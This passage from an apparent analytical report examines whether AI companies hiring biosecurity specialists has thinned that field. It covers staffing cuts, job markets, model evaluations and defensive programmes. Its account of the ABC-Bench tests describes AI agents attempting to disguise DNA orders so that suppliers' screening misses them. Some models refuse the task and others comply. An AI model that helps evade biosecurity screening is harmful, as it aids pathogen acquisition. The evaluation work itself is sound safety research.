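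The Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy was probably the largest part of the loss. Congress created it in 2022, after the mistakes of the COVID-19 pandemic, to coordinate the government's response to outbreaks. *As bird flu continues to spread, Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness*, a 2025 CNN report by Goodman, gives a staff of about 20, while NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* gives 15 at the peak in 2024. The 30 probably already includes these staff, so adding either figure to it would count many people twice.

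When CNN reported on the office, it was about to be down to one employee. Gerald Parker, whom the Trump administration had hired to lead its work on biosecurity and pandemics, later resigned, and the office was empty from mid-2025. In July 2026, with Ebola spreading in Africa, the administration appointed Sara Brenner to run it, on loan from the health department. It also brought back Rachel Idowu, an experienced epidemiologist, to the National Security Council. A former official told NOTUS that nobody could run such an office as "an army of one". *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government*, a periodically updated list from the health policy organisation KFF, names Brenner as director but shows the post of coordinator for global health security as vacant.

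The losses extended beyond White House pandemic staff. The administration shut a health security unit at the National Security Council, and reorganisations broke up the parts of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security that worked on biological threats. Leader's Edge (2025), an insurance industry magazine, described cuts to many biodefence programmes at agencies that had employed tens of thousands of people. Most of those people never worked on catastrophic risk, so their departures would barely change a count of the field limited to people who did.

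Biosecurity funding fell less sharply than staffing. The Council on Strategic Risks found that spending across several departments peaked in 2024 and declined slightly in the first year of Trump's second term, though the administration proposed further cuts. Participants at Livermore noted that the main biodefence strategies written after COVID-19 were still in force, but thought that much of what was needed to carry them out was gone, including the coordinating team at the White House. Buchanan and colleagues traced a cycle of boom and bust in White House interest over nearly 30 years and six administrations, so a specialist who enters government during a boom can reasonably expect a bust later in their career.

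Those who kept their jobs also had reason to be frustrated. Trump ordered that a revised policy on screening purchases of made-to-order genetic material be issued by August 2025, but it had not appeared a year later. The administration has released new rules on gain-of-function research, but only after missing its deadlines, which a former official blamed on staff who "keep turning over". A policy specialist whose work keeps stalling might well prefer to write safeguards that a company can put into use within weeks. This is an inference, since none of the former officials gave it as a reason for leaving.

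### Did they go to AI companies?

None of the published accounts of these cuts names anyone who lost a federal biosecurity job and then joined an AI company. Paul Friedrichs, who ran the pandemic office under Biden, told CNN that nearly all its staff had "gone on to other opportunities", but CNN's report does not identify them. Many may have returned to the agencies that had lent them to the office and continued to pay their salaries.

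AI companies hire from the same parts of government. Konrad noted that they employ former government agents and counter-terrorism experts. Arnett worked at two of the affected bodies before joining OpenAI, but her published biography does not say when she left either, so she may have moved before the cuts or for unrelated reasons. In July 2025 OpenAI also invited more than 50 government experts to its San Francisco headquarters to discuss using its models for biological defence. Such meetings could lead to job offers, but the invitation is not evidence that any were made.

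AI companies began paying for biosecurity expertise in 2023, when federal spending was still rising towards its peak, so later cuts cannot have started the movement. At most, the cuts left more experienced people looking for work from 2025, when the companies were hiring more of them.

Some of those people would have faced few obstacles to moving into AI work. A former intelligence or homeland security official could meet OpenAI's requirement of eight years' technical CBRN experience, though one who had only written policy might not. Such an official might also hold the clearance that CAISI wanted, but could have moved to another federal office instead. Nobody seems to have traced the 30 or so White House staff individually to find out whether more of them went into AI work or to other federal offices, though this would be feasible for so small a group.

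### Getting a first job

Other people may turn to AI because they cannot get into biosecurity. In a 2026 online forum post that started an argument, a young job-seeker wrote that there were plenty of introductory courses and research fellowships of two or three months. The next step, according to the post, was a full-time job, and few existed for people without a graduate degree or years of experience.

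The field's two best-known fellowships are little help at that stage. The Johns Hopkins programme requires a master's degree or doctorate, current doctoral study, or at least three years of relevant professional experience. The Fellowship for Ending Bioweapons requires a graduate degree or enrolment in a relevant doctoral programme. According to this account, small nonprofits are too busy to train beginners and prefer someone who already knows how Congress works or has a doctorate in microbiology. The job-seeker most strongly criticised the advice that further degrees are a waste of time, because employers keep hiring people who have them.

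AI safety was easier to enter than biosecurity. A student could learn the technical basics independently, complete a fellowship and start work at a nonprofit within about a year. Student groups at many universities offered ideas, contacts and sometimes money.

A staff member at 80,000 Hours replied with figures from its job board, which listed 287 biosecurity posts in 2025. Of these, 32 were for entry-level applicants only, 12 for entry-level or junior applicants (junior meaning one to four years' experience), 69 for junior applicants only, and 31 for junior or mid-career applicants. Half of the posts were therefore open to people with less than five years' experience, while only 40 were solely for people with ten or more. The staff member agreed that beginners had few opportunities, but thought the figures showed that a preference for experienced people was not the cause. The board misses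 some posts, and 80,000 Hours chooses what to list according to its own values.

The job-seeker answered that many of the entry-level listings were part-time projects, trial placements or forms for registering interest, and that many of the full-time junior posts also accepted senior applicants or required a graduate degree. At any one time, perhaps five to ten jobs were realistic for a young person without a doctorate. These impressions came from a personal search, mostly in the United States, and nobody checked them against the listings.

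Another participant pointed out that the requirements in an advertisement may differ from the experience of the person who gets the job. This is the main weakness of the 80,000 Hours figures. Nine in ten applicants for the Johns Hopkins fellowship fail, so employers with junior posts can probably choose people with much more experience than they asked for. Both sides may be right if many advertisements are nominally open to juniors but few juniors get the jobs. There were exceptions, such as an opening a SecureBio employee mentioned for a bioinformatics engineer with two years' experience and no further degree.

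The argument did not include a count of people who had given up on biosecurity and gone into AI. These people could not have met the requirements for the companies' main biology posts. They are more likely to have chosen general AI safety work at the start of their careers, before any biosecurity organisation employed them, so a count of specialists who left the field would miss them.

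## What shared expertise has the movement produced?

An AI company that hires a virologist gains expertise. Outsiders gain some too if they can read, check or use the virologist's work, and the biosecurity field benefits if the knowledge reaches people still working in it elsewhere. Many company publications meet only some of these conditions. For example, anyone can read Anthropic's account of its crop-disease exercise, but outsiders can't regrade the plans or give the same task to another company's model.

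The strongest examples of shared expertise come from groups that work alongside the AI companies, particularly SecureBio. Its staff have turned specialists' knowledge into tests that several companies use, and have published enough about some of these tests for critics to find faults in them.

### An exam written by virologists

Mythos 5 outscored human experts on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Jasper Götting joined SecureBio in the spring of 2024 to help lead work on the test, with support from the Frontier Model Forum, according to Ben Mueller's post announcing Donoughe's departure.

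Richard Moulange told 80,000 Hours that virologists wrote the exam's questions and refined them over several rounds of review. He said a typical question describes a failed experiment, often with a picture, such as one of a dish whose contents are the wrong colour, and asks what went wrong. The candidate chooses from about ten explanations, of which one to five are right, and must identify all the right ones to get the mark. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 172 of the 279 questions need images, and SecureBio left out explicitly hazardous material. The exam covers practical skills that a vaccine developer and an attacker would both need.

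Much of this expertise is tacit knowledge, which scientists learn in the lab and rarely write down. Many specialists had considered it one of the main barriers to biological weapons, because few people can work out why an experiment failed just by reading a textbook.

To make the comparison as generous to humans as it could, SecureBio gave virologists only questions on techniques in which they said they were truly expert, and let them use the internet. They still averaged 22.1 per cent, and teams of experts scored about 40. Moulange recalled that the best model in early 2025, probably OpenAI's o3, scored about 45 per cent. Mythos 5 scored 56 per cent in June 2026. The experts presumably did badly on a test written by experts because each author had met a particular fault in their own laboratory that most of their colleagues had not.

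Other developers use the exam too. Beam's developers reported that the model, released in late 2026, was among the highest scorers. They tested it on only the 107 questions without images, on which experts scored 21.1 per cent, so the result is weak evidence of how it would do on the full exam. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, reported that all the leading companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, had cited SecureBio's tests in their safety documents. Members of Congress also heard about the virology exam at a House committee hearing on AI and biology.

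The result is less well known among biosecurity specialists. Moulange said he still met experts in biosecurity and security studies who had never heard of the exam and who called tacit knowledge a barrier that AI would never overcome. He blamed nobody, but worried that such experts were advising decision-makers.

### The case against exams

In June 2025, Ho and Berg of Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, examined the biological tests of eight companies in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They found that automatically marked question-and-answer tests made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological tests, half of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. On most of the public question-and-answer tests, models had gone from scoring mostly below human experts in early 2023 to nearly perfect scores.

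Ho and Berg argued that a low score on such a test is reassuring, because a model that can't answer the questions probably can't help much. A high score is ambiguous. One widely used test asks models to spot errors that its designers inserted into published laboratory protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct protocol. Ho and Berg considered the virology exam much more informative than the other public tests, but no written exam measures whether someone has manual skill or access to a laboratory.

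They also found that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had apparently published nothing about whether they tested for biological risk. They concluded, more mildly than their title suggests, that the tests did not provide strong evidence that AI could help amateurs make biological weapons, but made it plausible enough that Anthropic's precautions were largely justified. Reducing the uncertainty would require harder tests, including trials with real people in real laboratories.

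### Asking models to do the work

Some of those harder tests came from the same outside evaluators. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, models that can run code and use other software, on three molecular biology tasks. Eight models tried each task ten times, and a computer graded the results against fixed criteria. The tasks are steps on one path towards obtaining a dangerous DNA sequence, but the benchmark does not cover the whole path.

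| Task | What the agent must do | Experts' average score | Expert attempts | Models' results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment Design | Divide a DNA sequence into pieces that a supplier can make and a laboratory can rejoin | 33% | 12 | Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% |
| Screening Evasion | Disguise the pieces so that suppliers' checks miss them | 22% | 13 | Models' weakest task; three models refused it entirely |
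| Liquid Handling Robot | Write code that makes a laboratory robot join the pieces | 20% | 9 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 100% |

The human experts had doctorates in molecular or computational biology, or equivalent industry experience, and averaged 24 per cent overall by Mueller's figure. They received $200 for each task they finished, could not use AI, and had at most five hours per task. They spent a total of 175 hours on about 35 attempts, close to the maximum, so many probably ran out of time. They made both biological mistakes and errors in programming logic. A specialist given a week, or a biologist working with a good programmer, would presumably have done better.

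Liu and colleagues reported that every model beat the median expert on all three tasks. That can't be quite right for Screening Evasion, one of the three, because Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt and so have no score. The researchers had worded the task to hide its purpose, but these models detected it anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and two models with freely downloadable weights refused little or nothing. Outsiders need comparisons like this to judge whose safeguards work, and a single company is unlikely to publish one.

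The team also tested whether the code worked in real experiments. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high, an older model, the instructions for a commercial DNA-assembly kit and photographs of the robot's work surface, and it wrote the code. A person told it which wells held what and passed back any error messages, but changed nothing else. All three experiments worked, and sequencing confirmed that the DNA had joined correctly. The model did better with the real robot than in simulation, perhaps because it had not always checked its code in the simulator, while the person in the laboratory kept returning errors until the code ran.

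Models did worst at Screening Evasion, for which no published method exists. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that models apply known techniques well but are weaker at inventing new ones. Anthropic's panels said something similar about Mythos 5.

### Novices in a laboratory

The most direct answer to Epoch AI's criticism came from Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. This may be the larger laboratory study that Anthropic said in September 2025 it was co-sponsoring.

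The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories use to deliver genes. Participants received no protocols or equipment training, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the people judging success did not know which group each participant was in.

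Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). With nine successes in total, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The confidence interval for the model group's success rate relative to the internet group's runs from about a quarter to more than two and a half times.

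Other measures tended to favour the people with AI models. In growing cells, 68.8 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without models, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The gap was larger, and significant, among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. People with models also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial, and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit.

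The chat records help explain the small effect. Models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in the cloning task they often supplied wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Participants with models asked for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

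*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a trial published the same month, found a much larger effect on computer-based biology tasks. Novices with models raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17. On the virology exam they scored 27.7 per cent, compared with 5.1 for novices with only the internet and 22 for the virologists.

Together, the two trials support Ho and Berg's doubts about exams. In mid-2025 a model could help a novice outscore an expert on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting and still make little difference to whether the novice's experiment worked. The trials don't show that this is still true, because the laboratory trial used models that are now more than a year old. The AI Security Institute's internal studies have since linked heavier use of models with more success in the laboratory.

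Outdated results are a common problem in this field. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) summarises a June 2025 meeting in Washington where one participant noted that the research then shaping policy had been published in 2024 and had tested models from 2022. Active Site published much faster, in about six months, but several new generations of models came out while readers were still considering the result.

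### What has come back to biosecurity

The movement has given biosecurity specialists outside the companies some benefits besides tests. At its biodefence summit in July 2025, OpenAI brought together nonprofits and invited government experts to discuss risks and explore how its models could speed up work on countermeasures and new therapies. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, participants focused on defensive uses and gave some attention to reducing the risk of misuse. Because the summit was invitation-only, others benefit only if the participants use what they learned in their own work.

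OpenAI has since given some biodefence groups access to its models. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* lets vetted institutions use versions that answer in more detail on sensitive biology but still block help with weapons. Only institutions that already have a service agreement with the company can apply. The Rosalind Biodefense programme of May 2026 is probably more useful for a small nonprofit. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, the company pays for access to GPT-Rosalind, its model for life-science research, and helps selected groups build defensive tools with it. Applicants can come from any country.

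Some of the early partners have long employed biosecurity specialists. Lawrence Livermore is using AI to help design medical countermeasures, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use GPT-Rosalind to screen modified enzymes. The vaccine coalition CEPI has access to the model for its work on developing vaccines faster, including against Ebola. The start-up Fourth Eon Biosecurity is testing the model for checking DNA orders. The company predicts what a sequence does, which might catch the redesigned proteins that Bruce Wittmann found could slip past checks for known sequences.

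Outsiders are using OpenAI's biodefense programmes, but in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) the company reserves the ability to narrow or withdraw access and excludes dangerous gain-of-function research. OpenAI announced them recently and has mostly described plans. It will take years to establish whether the programmes help partners detect outbreaks sooner or finish vaccines faster.

SecureBio is a smaller example of knowledge moving from AI work to defence. Its AI staff helped its pathogen-detection project build a tool that sorts suspicious genetic sequences, adds background information and passes the most worrying ones to human experts. Mueller and Donoughe described this as a collaboration between two teams in one organisation. A biologist who had moved to an AI company could not have helped as directly.

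AI companies have also publicly backed a policy that biosecurity specialists had wanted for years. On 4 June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with Meta's head of AI, signed an open letter asking Congress to require DNA suppliers to screen their orders. The full text appears in the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories wanted suppliers to check sequences, verify customers and keep records, so that investigators could trace an order that looked harmless on its own. The proposed rules would also cover makers of the machines that produce DNA.

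Many of the other signatories come from the field the companies recruit from. They include Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins centre, Kevin Esvelt, Jaime Yassif, Andrew Weber, Gerald Parker and Mueller. Jonas Sandbrink, the former Google DeepMind adviser, signed as co-founder and chief executive of the company BioTrust, so he did not stay in AI company work.

The letter's signatories also used some of what specialists had learned by testing models to argue for an old biosecurity measure. They told Congress that AI now outperforms virologists with doctorates on laboratory questions in their own specialities, which is the virology exam's main finding. They added that the evidence on present-day danger was "genuinely mixed", a fair description given the results of the novice trial.

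Two think tanks, the conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation and the nonpartisan Institute for Progress, organised the letter (Fortune, 2026), so the movement of staff should not get credit for it. Nobody has shown that biologists inside the companies persuaded their chief executives to sign. Screening also places little burden on AI companies, because the duty falls on DNA suppliers, although executives at several suppliers signed too. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the momentum to bipartisan agreement on national security, industry support and a series of biosecurity incidents.

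The U.S. government has since adopted part of the idea in a DNA screening policy for federally funded science. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative calls the new system workable but says Congress still has to extend screening to everyone else.

### What stays closed

Specialists have good reasons to keep some of this work secret. A question that tests whether a model can solve a difficult step in making a pathogen reveals which step is difficult, and its marking scheme reveals how to get past it. SecureBio therefore keeps several tests private. One is World Class Biology, a set of problems on which experts score under 15 per cent, often because the answers depend on unpublished insights. Another, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, covers pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential as weapons.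 Publishing the questions would also let them leak into the text that companies use to train their models, making the scores meaningless.

SecureBio has been most careful with ABLE, a test in which an agent must use specialised biological AI tools to enhance a pathogen that infects humans. According to Mueller, SecureBio reserves the test for independent assessment and does not license it openly. Mueller and Donoughe did publish the broad finding that agents used protein-design tools effectively but applied their knowledge inconsistently over a long series of steps.

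Private tests can still be shared to a limited extent. SecureBio licenses evaluations to several AI companies, and Beam's developers reported using the pathogen exam. Company staff learn a lot from running such a test, but a biosecurity researcher at a university learns only the score. Sharing is similarly limited for the lists of dangerous topics that SecureBio gave companies to help them remove that material from their models' training text. The lists informed the design of several leading models, but publishing them would show attackers what to study.

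Companies keep their own threat models and many of their results private for similar reasons. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was holding back details that could help people get around its safeguards, and a year later promised to publish "high-level findings" that would not be dangerous to spread.

Ho and Berg accepted this reasoning only in part, because companies also omitted details that seemed harmless. Anthropic had said, for example, that a fivefold uplift in its Opus 4 trial would signal significant additional risk. People with only the internet scored 25 per cent, so a fivefold uplift would require a score of 125 per cent, which is impossible unless scores can exceed 100 per cent. Anthropic had not published the range, so readers could not tell what the threshold meant, and knowing would not have helped an attacker. Anthropic has since published the rating scale its expert panels use,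 which helps, though the tasks are still private.

Secrecy also prevents comparison between companies' models. Ho and Berg could not say how OpenAI's o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's weapons-planning trial, although the two companies' models were about equally capable. If one company's biologists find a better way to measure risk, biologists elsewhere may spend months developing the same method.

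Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' meeting suggested publishing general findings and passing sensitive details to selected people through protected channels. SecureBio already does some of this. It has briefed national-security officials and staff at the American AI centre. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes its Bio Capabilities Index, which combines scores from several tests into one public number for each model, so anyone can follow the trend without seeing the test questions. However, some newer models score below older ones from the same company because they refuse more of the questions, and a reader who didn't know this might think they had become less capable.

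### Few people in between

Protected channels need people whom both sides trust, and such people seem to be few. Participants at the Livermore workshop in March 2026 thought that partnerships between government and industry had become the main feature of the American response to biological threats. But Buchanan and colleagues reported a "near absence of human capital" where the public and private sectors meet.

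Participants said this was because companies care about speed, growth and protecting their intellectual property, while officials care about deterrence, tracing attacks and long-term security. Participants wanted the government to employ more technical experts and to talk more regularly with AI companies and start-ups. They also suggested an industry association for biotechnology.

The finding covers biotechnology as a whole, so it is not a count of specialists who link AI companies with biosecurity. The workshop's host, Livermore, also had an interest in the subject, since it is a national laboratory and the summary praises those laboratories for connecting the sectors. The published work on AI and biology is still consistent with the finding, because the same few people appear in it repeatedly. Alex Kleinman of Active Site worked on both ABC-Bench and the novice trial. Luca Righetti, a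 senior author of the trial, commented on a draft of Ho and Berg's criticism, as did Donoughe and Götting, whose exam the criticism discussed.

A small group can work quickly, and its members evidently listen to critics, but it has little spare capacity. If two or three of these people joined companies that restrict what they can publish, outsiders might notice the difference within a year.

### When models pass the experts

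Donoughe thinks the field's main method of testing is reaching its limits. Evaluators have broken expert knowledge into small pieces, turned each piece into a question and asked other experts to check the answer. He argues that once models outperform the most capable scientists, nobody will be able to write the answer key, and every strong model will score near the top.

The virology exam hasn't reached that point. Mythos 5 still missed 44 per cent of the questions, and somebody knows the answer to each of those. Harder exams such as World Class Biology delay that point, but they require rarer experts and draw on a limited supply of unpublished insights.

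Donoughe's alternative is to set tasks that humans cannot do but can check. For example, a model might predict the result of an experiment that nobody has run, and a laboratory would then run it. Anthropic used a similar method when it asked Mythos 5 to predict Dyno Therapeutics' unpublished RNA measurements. SecureBio is investing heavily in such tests, and Donoughe called the early results promising. The tests don't work for new theories, judgements or choices of research direction, because it may take years to find out whether these were good. Donoughe acknowledged that the most important science is of this kind.

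He also wanted evaluators to study scientists and models working together, since testing a model alone can mislead. In the novice trial, for example, participants got far less information from the models than the models could provide.

If Donoughe is right, companies and evaluators will need fewer biologists to write questions and more to run experiments, supervise trials and keep unpublished data. Many of those people work in ordinary university and biotechnology laboratories, so hiring them would take less from the small biosecurity field than hiring its policy specialists or threat modellers does. He expects some of their advantage to fade as well. SecureBio has found that scientists tend to overestimate their own abilities, how much they agree with one another, and how hard it would be to write down what they know. Threat modelling may stay valuable for longer because it depends partly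 on the intentions of hostile groups, which laboratory experiments cannot reveal.

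## Has the movement thinned the biosecurity workforce?

When a specialist leaves biosecurity for an AI company, some of their old work may continue in the new job. The interest in AI that created the job may also bring new people into biosecurity. Thinning here means a net loss after allowing for both:

net loss = (people who left × share of their biosecurity work that stopped) − newcomers

The field has thinned if the result is above zero, and has grown if it is below.

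This section counts people as having left if they moved from the narrow biosecurity field to an AI company or a government AI institute from 2023 onwards. Staff at SecureBio and similar nonprofits count as still in the field, even if they test AI models full time, because Chris Bakerlee's estimate of about 160 people includes organisations devoted to biological risk.

The share of earlier work that stopped varies a lot. Someone who starts advising a company one day a week gives up about a fifth. Gryphon Scientific's staff may have given up almost none when Deloitte bought the firm. The share is hardest to judge when someone drops research on respirators to test AI models full time. It is 100 per cent in the view of anyone who mainly cares about respirators, but well below that if model testing counts as biosecurity.

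Newcomers offset departures only if they come from outside the field and would not have entered it without AI funding or interest in AI. If a think tank replaces a departing analyst with one from another think tank, the vacancy moves to the second. Counting refilled posts would therefore make the field look better staffed than it is.

### A worked example

Nobody has measured any of the three inputs, so the values below are illustrative. The last row compares the result with Bakerlee's 160.

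| | Low loss | Middle | High loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who left for AI companies or institutes | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| Share of their biosecurity work that stopped | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Work lost, in full-time people | 1.25 | 7.5 | 30 |
| Newcomers who came because of AI | 40 | 20 | 5 |
| Net result | Gain of about 39 | Gain of 12.5 | Loss of 25 |
| As a share of 160 | 24% gain | 8% gain | 16% loss |

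The public record shows only one person, Anjali Gopal, leaving the narrow field for a job at an AI company, which is close to the lowest figure for departures. The highest figure would be nearly a fifth of the field. Contract work and unpublished moves make it very likely that more than one person has left, but no public source shows how many.

Within these ranges, the number of newcomers is the only input that can turn the middle column's gain into a loss on its own. If five newcomers arrive instead of 20, the field loses 2.5 people. It still gains five people if either 30 people leave instead of 15 or the leavers' biosecurity work stops completely.

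Different ranges could give a different answer, but whatever the values, a field that gains more people than it loses cannot have thinned on this measure, because nobody can stop more than all of their work. The share of work that stopped affects whether the result is a gain or a loss only when departures outnumber newcomers. In the middle column, eight newcomers would offset the loss.

### The people who say the field is short-handed

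Abbey wrote in *A call for biosecurity fieldbuilding* in March 2026 that Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which funds programmes that bring people into a field, now thought biosecurity was probably neglected relative to AI safety, meaning that the next training programme would probably do more good in biosecurity. Abbey knew of a handful of programmes on AI and biology but little training on physical defences, and of only one organisation, the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub, that worked solely on bringing people into biosecurity.

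The replies added to that list. One respondent named five university research programmes in Britain and the United States with biosecurity tracks, though none was solely about biosecurity. The organiser of an introductory course had received nearly 40 applications from people who wanted to run local versions, with three weeks left to apply. A staff member at the Cambridge hub had worked on the community full time for only about five months, after two or three years part time.

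Abbey's judgement is good evidence of a shortage, because the team sees applications from both fields. It is much weaker evidence of thinning, since a field can be short of people without losing any. Abbey credited AI safety's progress largely to its training programmes and did not mention specialists leaving biosecurity. The simplest explanation is that AI safety recruited newcomers faster.

Others also consider people the main constraint. Coefficient Giving said that its "biggest constraint is people, not funding", though this covered its grantmakers for AI and biosecurity together. In spring 2026 it was hiring at least ten more grantmakers and senior generalists for five teams. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, wrote that ways to reduce the risk exist but the teams to research and deploy them do not. Their employer, BlueDot Impact, runs a biosecurity course and gives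 grants to founders. All of these organisations were recruiting, which gave them reason to stress the shortage but also let them see it up close.

In *10 big projects for reducing bio x-risk*, Bakerlee (2026) thought the field was especially short of people who could take charge of a project and finish it quickly, and that a lack of technical credentials was rarely the obstacle. He called it a common misconception that good biosecurity work requires a background in biology. One of his ten projects is finding people to lead the other nine, which include stockpiling protective equipment, testing home-made respirators, and persuading governments to hold more food.

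If Bakerlee is right, the field may be able to replace a virologist who leaves for an AI company. Losing someone who has built a programme from nothing would do more damage, and AI companies want such people too. OpenAI, for example, advertised for a research lead to make decisions across a whole area of risk.

Departures would also do more damage in the smallest specialities. Bakerlee counted about ten people working full time on mirror life, hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary cells. Such bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Losing one person would shrink that group by about a tenth but barely change a total of 160.

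Another of the ten projects resembles work AI companies already pay for. Bakerlee wanted a permanent team to test the safeguards of DNA suppliers, AI companies and other firms by trying to get past them. He said basically nobody was doing this systematically and full time. Company red teamers have much of the necessary experience, but they mainly test their own employer's models. AI companies may therefore have hired some of the people who could have formed such a team. Bakerlee did not make this claim, and he named nobody who had left this kind of work.

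### Hiring since 2025

The best evidence against thinning comes from SecureBio, whose AI team tripled in size in 2025, according to Mueller and Donoughe. It added people in virology, machine learning, software engineering and policy, but they did not give the headcounts. Growing from five to fifteen people would have added ten, while growing from ten to thirty would have added twenty, more than the departures in the middle column of the worked example.

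Much of the money behind this growth came from concern about AI. SecureBio received several grants from the AI companies' Frontier Model Forum, payments from companies for tests and licences, and a multi-year Coefficient Giving grant that allowed it to hire. It also won a contract from the American AI centre and a role in another for the EU's AI Office. AI companies may have hired some specialists away from biosecurity, but their demand for testing also created jobs for others.

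Some of SecureBio's recruits were new to biosecurity, including Seth Donoughe, who led the team and had been a cell biologist until he joined. Others may have come from health-security centres or other nonprofits, which would leave gaps there, but SecureBio has not published where its recruits worked before.

Tessa and Anemone (2026) reported more hiring in *GCBR Organization Updates, June 2026*, a newsletter that collects news from organisations working on global catastrophic biological risks. Active Site, which ran the laboratory trial with novices, had recently added eight people: three associate scientists, a laboratory manager, two fellows and two interns. SecureBio's detection team, which looks for new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs, had hired five.

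The next month's issue, GCBR Organization Updates (2026), listed eight more hires. The British think tank CLTR hired three senior people for its biosecurity unit. The grant-maker Sentinel Bio hired three, including a chief of staff and an operations lead, and Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team hired two, one of whom had worked there before.

The two issues list 21 arrivals, or 16 without the interns, the fellows and the returning grantmaker. Those 16 people joined just five organisations, and their number is equal to a tenth of Bakerlee's 160. But organisations write their own entries, and they are much more likely to announce arrivals than departures. An unknown number of the 16 also came from elsewhere in the field.

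The two published estimates of the field's size also suggest that it has grown. In an August 2025 interview with Wiblin, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads biosecurity at Coefficient Giving, said that fewer than 100 people worked full time on strategies that would cover the worst catastrophes. Less than a year later, Bakerlee, who works on his team, put the figure at about 160. If both had counted the same kinds of worker, the field would have grown by more than 60 per cent.

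The field probably did not grow as fast as these estimates suggest. Snyder-Beattie counted work on the worst-case scenarios, while Bakerlee included everyone at organisations devoted to the problem. This difference could account for the whole increase. Still, if AI companies had seriously depleted the field, the same team would probably not have reached a higher estimate a year later, unless Bakerlee had also counted company staff.

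Some organisations can also now do the same work with fewer people. SecureBio's detection team uses AI models to check suspicious genetic sequences, which has cut its human reviewers' workload by about 80 per cent. Where this happens, a fall in staff numbers will overstate the loss of capacity.

### What the new fellowships add

Several organisations that train people for AI safety have begun to train them for biosecurity as well. MATS, a research training programme, opened its first biosecurity track in autumn 2026, with a ten-week round that ended on 4 December. MATS said it was starting the track because AI models were speeding up dangerous work faster than existing defences could handle. SPAR, a mentoring programme, had added a biosecurity stream earlier that year. Since both programmes were already known for AI safety, AI probably drew their biosecurity fellows into the field.

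Pivotal's Frontier Biodefense Fellowship started in the same year. *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* argued that a single cohort of at least 20 fellows could greatly expand work on physical defences, a field of perhaps fewer than 30 people. That is true only if most of the fellows stay in the field, because twenty people working for nine weeks do about as much as one person working for three and a half years. Pivotal offers up to two more months of funding for strong projects, which helps a little.

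The result depends on how many fellows find jobs in the field. In the middle column of the worked example, eight fellows from a cohort of 20 staying in the field would offset the departures. MATS reports that 80 per cent of its alumni who graduated before 2025 work in AI safety or security, equivalent to 16 out of 20. But those alumni entered a field with many more employers. Bakerlee put the number of organisations working on AI safety at more than 200, while people starting out in biosecurity have found few full-time jobs they could realistically get. A biosecurity fellowship is therefore likely to place a smaller share of its graduates, and some of those it does place may go to AI companies.

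Other programmes focus on people who might lead projects. Renaissance Philanthropy is running a biosecurity accelerator from late October 2026 to February 2027. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which closed in May, offered to fund fellowships, events and accelerators that would get talented people into the field more quickly. Both came after Abbey's call in March, so the gap Abbey described had probably narrowed somewhat by the end of the year.

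The new places lean towards AI. MATS's track is about biological risk from AI, and the fellowships run by ERA and CBAI are both called AI x Biosecurity. Pivotal's fellowship covers physical defences as well as AI and policy, but the share of its 20 or more fellows who worked on physical defences is unknown. The total could grow while the small group working on physical defences stayed the same size or shrank.

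Work on physical defences can also lose staff time when nobody changes employer. CLTR's entry in the July newsletter included a paper on using AI to check the customers of DNA suppliers, a talk on gaps in policy for AI and biology, and comments to *The Economist* on terrorists using AI. Its director of biosecurity policy, Cassidy Nelson, had joined the European Commission's panel of experts under the EU's AI law. This is all biosecurity work, so it does not count as a loss in the equation. But AI work takes such a team's time from other work, and there is no public record of how these organisations' staff divide their time.

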